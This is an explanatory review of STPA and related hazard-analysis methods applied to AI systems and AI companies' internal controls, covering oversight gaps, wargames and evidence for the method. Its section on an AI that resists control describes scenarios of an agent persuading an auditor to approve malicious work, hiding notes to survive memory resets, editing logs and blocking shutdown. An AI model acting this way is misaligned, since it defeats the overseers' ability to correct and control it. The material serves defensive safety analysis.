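The first analysis used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method that Cody Fleming developed at MIT in 2015 for systems that exist only as a concept. The analyst takes a description of how a system is meant to operate and checks whether each control loop is complete, whether the responsibilities are adequate and whether the controllers coordinate. Carlucci and colleagues wrote such a description for their generic company and derived a model with 15 controllers and 21 control relationships.

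The researchers worked in two passes. In the first, they used only company documents and laws in force, and where these did not address a question of governance, they recorded a gap rather than guessing. In the second, they compared the requirements from the first pass with other evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. Outsiders could check a requirement marked "unknown" only if the company disclosed more information.

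The first pass produced about 50 items. The public documents are fairly detailed about monitoring and code review, so most items there concern quantities, such as whether a review about 30 minutes after the event is fast enough for an agent that acts much faster. There is less detail about who sets the rules and who coordinates the work. Four control actions have no named person or team to carry them out:

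- maintaining the policy on what the AI may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting a model, or rerouting its work, when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

SB 53 requires the second and fourth. A company must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

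Another four gaps concern enforcement. The documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, restricted environments and automated tests that flag changes affecting security. They do not identify who writes the policy each one enforces. Without such a person, the company has no feedback on how its policies change over time. Reviewers might approve a hundred small exceptions, each reasonable by itself, and never consider whether they are safe together.

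The remaining pattern is an imbalance in authority. A senior safety officer can authorise temporary use of a model before its audit is complete, but Carlucci and colleagues found nobody with named authority to reduce a model's use. However, their list of control relationships gives the same officer decisions that "authorise or restrict" deployment scope. The gap therefore appears to be narrower, in that no named person can reduce a model's use after the company has approved it. This is also the third item in the list above, so the imbalance partly repeats it.

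Carlucci and colleagues' findings show that outsiders could not verify some important controls, two of which the law requires. The researchers do not conclude that companies lack these controls, because a company may have a responsible team that it has never named in public. The findings describe the public record of June 2026. Companies revise their frameworks, so readers should check the current versions before citing any of these gaps as open.

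#### A stop command that comes too late

The STPA uses a much simpler diagram than the STECA. A safety and security oversight team is at the top, followed by a software engineer and an AI coding agent, with the company's codebase at the bottom. The engineer and the agent are each both a controller and a controlled process. Carlucci and colleagues derived 22 unsafe control actions from seven control actions.

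The example they discuss most is a command from the oversight team to stop an instance of the AI, given after the AI has already produced harmful output. Their scenarios include these:

1. The team recognises the danger, but the company's decision procedure takes too long.
2. A warning signal exists, but a delay or a queue keeps it from reaching the team in time.
3. Automated systems have already picked up the harmful output, so stopping the AI does not undo the damage.

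No component has to fail in any of these cases. In the late refinery evacuation, too, the gas alarms worked, but no procedure made a particular person responsible for acting on them. The scenarios also need different remedies. The company could authorise someone in advance to stop the AI without a meeting, which would help with the first scenario but not the third.

The system constraints include a more general remedy. If the AI works faster than people can detect a problem and intervene, the system must slow the AI down or hold back its output until oversight catches up. This constraint comes from a hazard about speed, but the analysis links the late stop command only to other hazards, so an engineer following the links would miss the constraint that fits the command best. The error is easy to correct, and it shows why analysts should check the links as well as the entries.

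A language model drafted about 250 of the scenarios. After a check, a separate instance of the model grouped them into 35 general scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as candidates, since a model's suggestions can skew what the analysts consider.

Their advice to regulators also draws on FRAM, a method for studying how ordinary variation in work can erode safeguards. They recommend that regulators require companies to report operational figures regularly, such as the time from an alert to an intervention and the volume of AI-written changes per reviewer. These figures would indicate whether the controls described in safety frameworks still work. Some of the figures could help an attacker, so companies would publish only aggregates and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

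### Engineering AI products

Engineers who build a product have access to its design, so their task is closer to the one STPA was made for. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has promoted this use of STPA for several years. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) presented STPA for software that contains language models. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) covered CAST. The institute also ran an introductory webcast on STPA for AI systems in April 2026 (Software Engineering Institute, 2026).

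The institute's most informative result comes from a wargame, which its researchers presented at MIT's STAMP workshop in March 2026. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) applied STPA-Sec, a version of the method for analyzing deliberate attacks, to a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base. AI controllers let one person supervise the whole swarm. The defenders applied STPA-Sec to the design and chose protections. The attackers used a modified form of the method and had incomplete knowledge of the system.

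Both teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders ranked death and injury first, while the attackers ranked the loss of sensitive information first. The attackers also identified a hazard that the defenders had missed, a drone becoming uncontrollable. They devised 21 attacks, 11 of which the defenders had not anticipated. Ten of the 21 succeeded at least partly.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks, but the exercise cannot establish this because no team worked without the method for comparison. At least one attack also needed a practical test to determine whether it would work. The defenders missed more than half the attacks even though they knew their own design and used a structured method. This result more clearly supports having a second team try to defeat an analysis.

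*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), presented at the same workshop, describes an unfinished STPA from Amazon Robotics. The robots carry goods around warehouses at up to two metres per second, in spaces they share with workers. An AI system combines laser and camera data to locate people and objects. Negri lists nine unsafe control actions, nine selected scenarios and eight safety requirements.

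In several of the scenarios, every component works as designed. In one, 50 robots operate in a system designed for 20, and a processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. A robot at full speed travels about 30 centimetres in the extra time. In another, the colour of the warehouse lighting changes and the AI's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without setting off an alarm.

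The requirements do not fully cover the overloaded fleet. One requires a robot to issue a stop command no more than 100 milliseconds after it detects a person within braking distance. The 100 milliseconds start at detection, so a robot could meet this requirement and still stop too late if overload delayed the detection.

Negri also emphasises two unsafe control actions that are specific to AI and would hardly be captured by older methods. In both, the AI passes wrong or late information about the surroundings to the rest of the robot. Under the *STPA Handbook*'s definitions, this information is feedback, so these problems belong among the causes in step 4. The analysis still finds them, but the number of unsafe control actions is a poor measure of what the method added.

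The proposed solution is a supervisor program between the human operator and the robot's navigation system. It would check for unfamiliar inputs and failing sensors and slow the robot in stages, whereas the existing design can only continue or make an emergency stop. It would also resend a safety command if the robot did not acknowledge it. Negri counts all eight requirements as satisfied by the proposed design, but Amazon had not yet scheduled the 30-day pilot with ten robots or the six-month trial with 120.

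*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use a language model to help safety engineers with hazard analysis, much as Carlucci and colleagues did. The controllers include the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include a report issued with unresolved errors and two results that come from different versions of the model without anyone noticing. Users of such a tool would need a record of the model version and every check so that later readers could tell how the analysis was produced.

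Barrett and colleagues also credit Elif Ayvali with showing, in a 2025 essay, how developers could apply STPA while building an AI system.

### Use by the leading AI developers

The studies of frontier AI described here are demonstrations by outside researchers. Barrett and colleagues invented their example, Mylius used a published threat model, and Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a company from documents. None of them had the operational data to check whether the hazards occur in practice. Amazon and Google have applied STPA to their own products, but the cases they presented at MIT workshops concern warehouse robots and a software design, not the training or deployment of a frontier model.

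In September 2025, Mylius wrote that frontier AI companies did not describe in detail any structured approach to identifying and analysing hazards. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues were still recommending that developers apply methods such as STPA to their internal use of AI. A developer could have run an STPA on its models without announcing it, but outsiders could not judge the result unless the developer published the analysis or let an auditor see it.

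## How to judge an STPA, and what the method cannot do

An auditor who gets to see a developer's STPA can check it against SAE J3307, a standard published in March 2025 by SAE International, an engineering standards organisation. The 42-page standard, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (SAE International, 2025), sets out the terms and lists the objectives, activities and required deliverables for every part of the four steps. Vernacchia (2025), in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*, reports that practitioners from more than 47 companies worked on it over five years. A companion document, J3187, gives advice on how to do the work. A customer can now write J3307 into a contract and check whether the supplier complied.

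### An audit against the standard

*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of this kind. A government had paid for a multi-year STPA of an important information system. The engineers were talented, but the project was not producing what its sponsor expected. The sponsor had to decide whether to continue, change course or pause. The auditors read the control structures, hazards, unsafe control actions and scenarios, interviewed the people involved, and scored the project on 70 items from the standard.

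| Score | Meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 57 |
| 1 | Partially addressed | 10 |
| 2 | Mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3 | Fully addressed | 0 |
| – | Not applicable | 2 |

The team had used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the required activities. Thomas and Young attribute this to the team having no experienced facilitator, no formal training, and no implementation plan to settle who would take part and who would review the results.

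The scores are a little harsh, because the team did at least part of its work before the standard existed. The audit also cannot show that a properly executed STPA would have succeeded. Thomas co-developed STPA and Young created STPA-Sec, so both have an interest in blaming the execution. If every bad result is blamed on the team, no project could be evidence against STPA.

Their advice is still sensible. They recommend that customers for high-consequence projects require certified practitioners, an implementation plan and a formal sign-off by the lead STPA engineer. For a first project, they suggest two to five days of training, followed by work with a facilitator, assigned deliverables and regular reviews. The US Air Force took one to two weeks to follow these steps before a flight test of an aircraft flown by AI.

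A team can meet all these conditions and still write a poor analysis, so a reviewer should also test the content. The mistakes in the sepsis example suggest what to ask for:

| What to ask for | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| The losses, and any the team left out | A stakeholder is on the list, but none of the losses is theirs |
| The hazards | A hazard describes one person's mistake or a missing feature |
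| The control structure, checked by people who do the work | Nobody can say who sends a command or when they last sent it |
| The unsafe control actions | Cells are blank without a reason, or the context is only what the controller believed |
| The loss scenarios | They are single factors, or none covers a correct command that has no effect |
| The requirements, each with an owner | A requirement does not trace back to a loss |
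| The design changes that resulted | There are none |

### The evidence that STPA works

In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson refers to hundreds of comparisons between STPA and older methods, some from controlled studies and others from industry. She says that all of them favour STPA, which finds more critical requirements or design flaws, and that STPA needed orders of magnitude fewer resources in every comparison that measured cost. The older methods include fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects.

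Leveson's slides do not name any of these studies, so readers cannot check their designs or numbers. A convincing test of the claim would give two equally skilled teams the same design and number of hours, with one using STPA and the other FMEA or fault trees, and count the real flaws each team found and missed. The slides do report that one large defence contractor claims a return on investment of 15–20%, which would be surprisingly low if STPA had replaced methods costing ten or a hundred times as much.

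*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a more detailed test, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 experts from the FAA and other bodies, including NASA and the European regulator, learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety assessment. They then compared their findings with the original assessments and with incidents in service that neither group of analysts had known about.

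One of the systems shuts down an engine that is stuck at high thrust, which can keep an aircraft from running off the runway. In flight, the same command would be an unsafe control action. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) reports three flaws that could make software shut down both engines. One could do so without any component failing, because three systems interacted badly if the pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions. Aircraft had lost both engines this way in 2016 and 2018, and the flaws behind both events matched the experts' findings. After the 2018 event, the aircraft was stuck on the runway, and maintenance staff could not locate the problem because nothing had broken.

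This is good evidence that STPA can reveal dangerous flaws that certification missed, but it does not show how often it does so. The plan had no comparison group that took a second look with fault trees, and any second look might have found something. Calculating a success rate would also require counting incidents that the STPA analysts failed to anticipate, but vanHoudt and Thomas describe only two incidents, both of which matched the analysis.

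In the survey at the end, 87% of participants said that safety assessments should include STPA, and nobody said they should not. When asked whether STPA would catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, 69% said yes, 6% said no and 25% did not answer. The percentages are consistent with a group of 16 people. The participants were experienced regulators, but they had just been taught the method and already knew what had gone wrong with the 737 MAX.

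Google has the most experience applying STPA to software. Falzone and Thomas described its pilot in 2021. According to Mylius, two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months, and finding the defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four other major incidents. Google engineers writing for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, say each analysis takes weeks of one engineer's time and report hundreds of scenarios from some of the company's most complex systems.

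Their main example is a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than its quota. The unsafe control action is to reduce the quota below what the service needs. In 2021, the program received a figure for a critical service's usage that was far too low and calculated a new quota from it. The program waited several weeks before applying the change so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a message that the change was pending. The result was a major outage. The engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated quotas and much less to the information it used, which they report is common in the systems they analyse.

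The example explains the method well but is weak evidence for it, because the readers, and probably the writers, already knew about the outage. The course warns students about this kind of hindsight. Thomas and colleagues make the stronger claim that engineers at Google have several times used STPA to identify flaws weeks before those flaws led to a major outage. Predictions cannot benefit from hindsight, but judging their value would require a full record that included the ones that did not come true.

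Much of this evidence comes from the method's developers. Leveson created STPA, and Thomas is an author of the Google pilot, the aviation evaluation, the audit and the Google workshop slides. The regulators and Google's engineers did much of the work themselves, so their results are more credible than the developers' claims alone.

AI developers may still object to the time an STPA takes. Mylius replies that analysts can limit the work to the losses that matter most and reuse parts of a control structure for other products. Expertise may be harder to find than time. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn enough in a few weeks, but Thomas and Van Houdt write that a facilitator typically needs years of experience leading large projects, and that teams without one have limited success. In 2024, even the FAA lacked specific enough criteria for reviewing an STPA that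 a manufacturer submitted.

### Disagreement, ranking and completeness

Two competent teams can analyse the same system and get different results. Carlucci and colleagues accept that this applies to their own work, since analysts have to choose the losses, the boundary and the controllers. They say STPA makes these judgements open to inspection but doesn't remove them. If one team finds a hazard that another missed, they can compare diagrams to see where they diverged, but only if somebody pays for a second team. Numerical methods have the same problem. Leveson mentions two evaluations of probabilistic risk assessment, one from the 1980s and one from 2002, in which results varied by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

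A more serious limitation is that STPA does not estimate probabilities. A manager with 300 scenarios and money to fix 30 can start with those that could kill someone, but if 200 of them could, STPA does not rank those 200. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left their results unranked because they could not estimate likelihood from public information. They leave the ranking to people inside a company who have its incident records. J3307 has an appendix on risk estimation, so users of the standard can add a ranking.

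Quantitative risk modelling is the main alternative. The analyst divides a threat into steps, estimates the probability of each and combines them. For three steps that must all occur, the result is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where p₂ is the probability of the second step given the first, and p₃ is the probability of the third given both. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. This approach is workable for cyberattacks, because a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK describes the usual steps and analysts have decades of data on them. Loss of control has neither, and tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave are still too immature to supply the numbers.

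Leveson goes further and rejects probabilistic assessment altogether for software and new designs. She adds that every accident she has seen had an assessment showing it could not happen. But this sample includes only accidents, so it leaves out systems with similar assessments that never had an accident.

No one can prove that an STPA, or any other hazard analysis, is complete. Checking all four kinds of unsafe control action covers only the commands and controllers in the diagram. Mylius argues that unsystematic methods are worse, because a reviewer has no way to check their coverage. With an STPA, a reviewer can at least see which cells of the table are empty, though not what is missing from the diagram. The best remedy is to check the analysis against every new incident and near miss, and to correct the diagram when one does not fit it.

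### Gradual change in normal work

An analysis based on public documents shows how a company intends to control its AI, but its employees may work differently. Safety researchers call the intended version "work as imagined" and the actual version "work as done". The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is used to study work as done. The analyst divides the work into functions and describes each by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. Because one function's output can be another's input or control, small variations can spread and combine. The analyst then asks what would happen if several functions were performed as loosely as is acceptable at the same time.

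Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to their imaginary AI company and found four ways in which good safeguards could get worse without anything failing:

- The same pressures lead staff to grant more exceptions, remove alerts that never caught anything and review more code per person, so safeguards that should back each other up become weaker together.
- The company switches to a new model overnight, while its monitoring is still calibrated to the old one.
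- The AI's code accumulates in the codebase until staff are judging its new work against tests and examples that it wrote.
- Reviewers read the AI's explanation along with its code, then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

An STPA could include all of these as loss scenarios. FRAM makes them easier to notice because the analyst looks for combinations of small, acceptable changes. But it does not solve the problem of access, because it is meant for people who can observe the work. Carlucci and colleagues could not, so their four patterns are hypotheses. They also had to set aside FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little, which is untrue of AI agents. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions.

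### An AI that resists control

That last assumption would be wrong for an AI trying to evade its controllers, but STPA does not depend on it. Mylius includes one scenario in which an AI agent persuades a human auditor to approve malicious work, and another in which it hides notes in local files so that they survive a memory reset.

Even so, an adversary makes every gap in the analysis more dangerous. A loose sensor causes harm only when conditions happen to allow it, but an AI that wanted to avoid oversight would look for the scenarios the analysts missed. Covering 90% of the scenarios might prevent most accidents and still not stop such an AI. More feedback, the usual remedy for a false belief, is also less reliable if the AI writes the reports or can edit the logs. The requirements should therefore rely on feedback that the AI cannot influence, and a separate team should try to defeat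 the safeguards, as the attackers did in the drone wargame.

STPA also assumes that control is possible. The Google engineers list four conditions for control, which Leveson adapted from the cybernetics pioneer W. R. Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system and a way to observe its state. People overseeing an AI far more capable than themselves might have only the goal. An analyst could still draw an arrow labelled "shut down" and complete all four steps of STPA, even though the AI could block the command.

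A careful analyst can reply by testing every arrow against the four conditions. A finding that no available control action could enforce a safety constraint is a reason not to deploy the system. But the method does not require this test. Barrett and colleagues say that their framework is not meant to settle whether companies should train or deploy more capable systems. Someone has to decide whether control is feasible before an analysis of the controls can be reassuring.

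### Language models as analysts

STPA produces a lot of text in a fixed format, so it is an obvious task for language models. The published tests mostly used models that are now old. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from 2025 or earlier carry out STPA and FRAM by themselves. ChatGPT gave fuller answers and kept to the requested format better, but both were weak. Neither reasoned about the system as a whole. They also did not build on their own earlier answers, which is a basic fault in STPA because each step depends on the one before.

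In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) kept people in charge of the important decisions. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. Starting from 20 stakeholders and 145 losses, they arrived at 1,159 hazards. The model's work on these hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged them into 50 under human supervision. The researchers say that without a systematic analysis they would not have thought of one of these, which was recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions.

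Another of the 50 entries is that the system has no central dashboard for monitoring its performance. This is a missing solution, not a hazard, so the rules for step 1 exclude it. Fifty is also several times the seven to ten that the *STPA Handbook* suggests. The model made entries easy to produce, but people still had to decide which ones mattered, and Hong and colleagues designed controls for only three.

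The accuracy figures also need care. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) cite two earlier studies in which about half of the models' output or less was correct. They gave GPT-4o the whole control diagram along with the losses and hazards, asked for 50 entries at a time, and report a high degree of accuracy. However, the test case came from the *STPA Handbook*, which has been free online since 2018, so the model may have seen the answers in training. They counted an entry as wrong if it was irrelevant to the system or made up, which measures how much of the output an engineer must discard but not how many real hazards the model missed.

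Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so none of these results is a good estimate of what current models can do. A better test would give the model an unpublished design with known flaws, count the flaws it found and missed, and measure how long an engineer needed to check the rest of its output.
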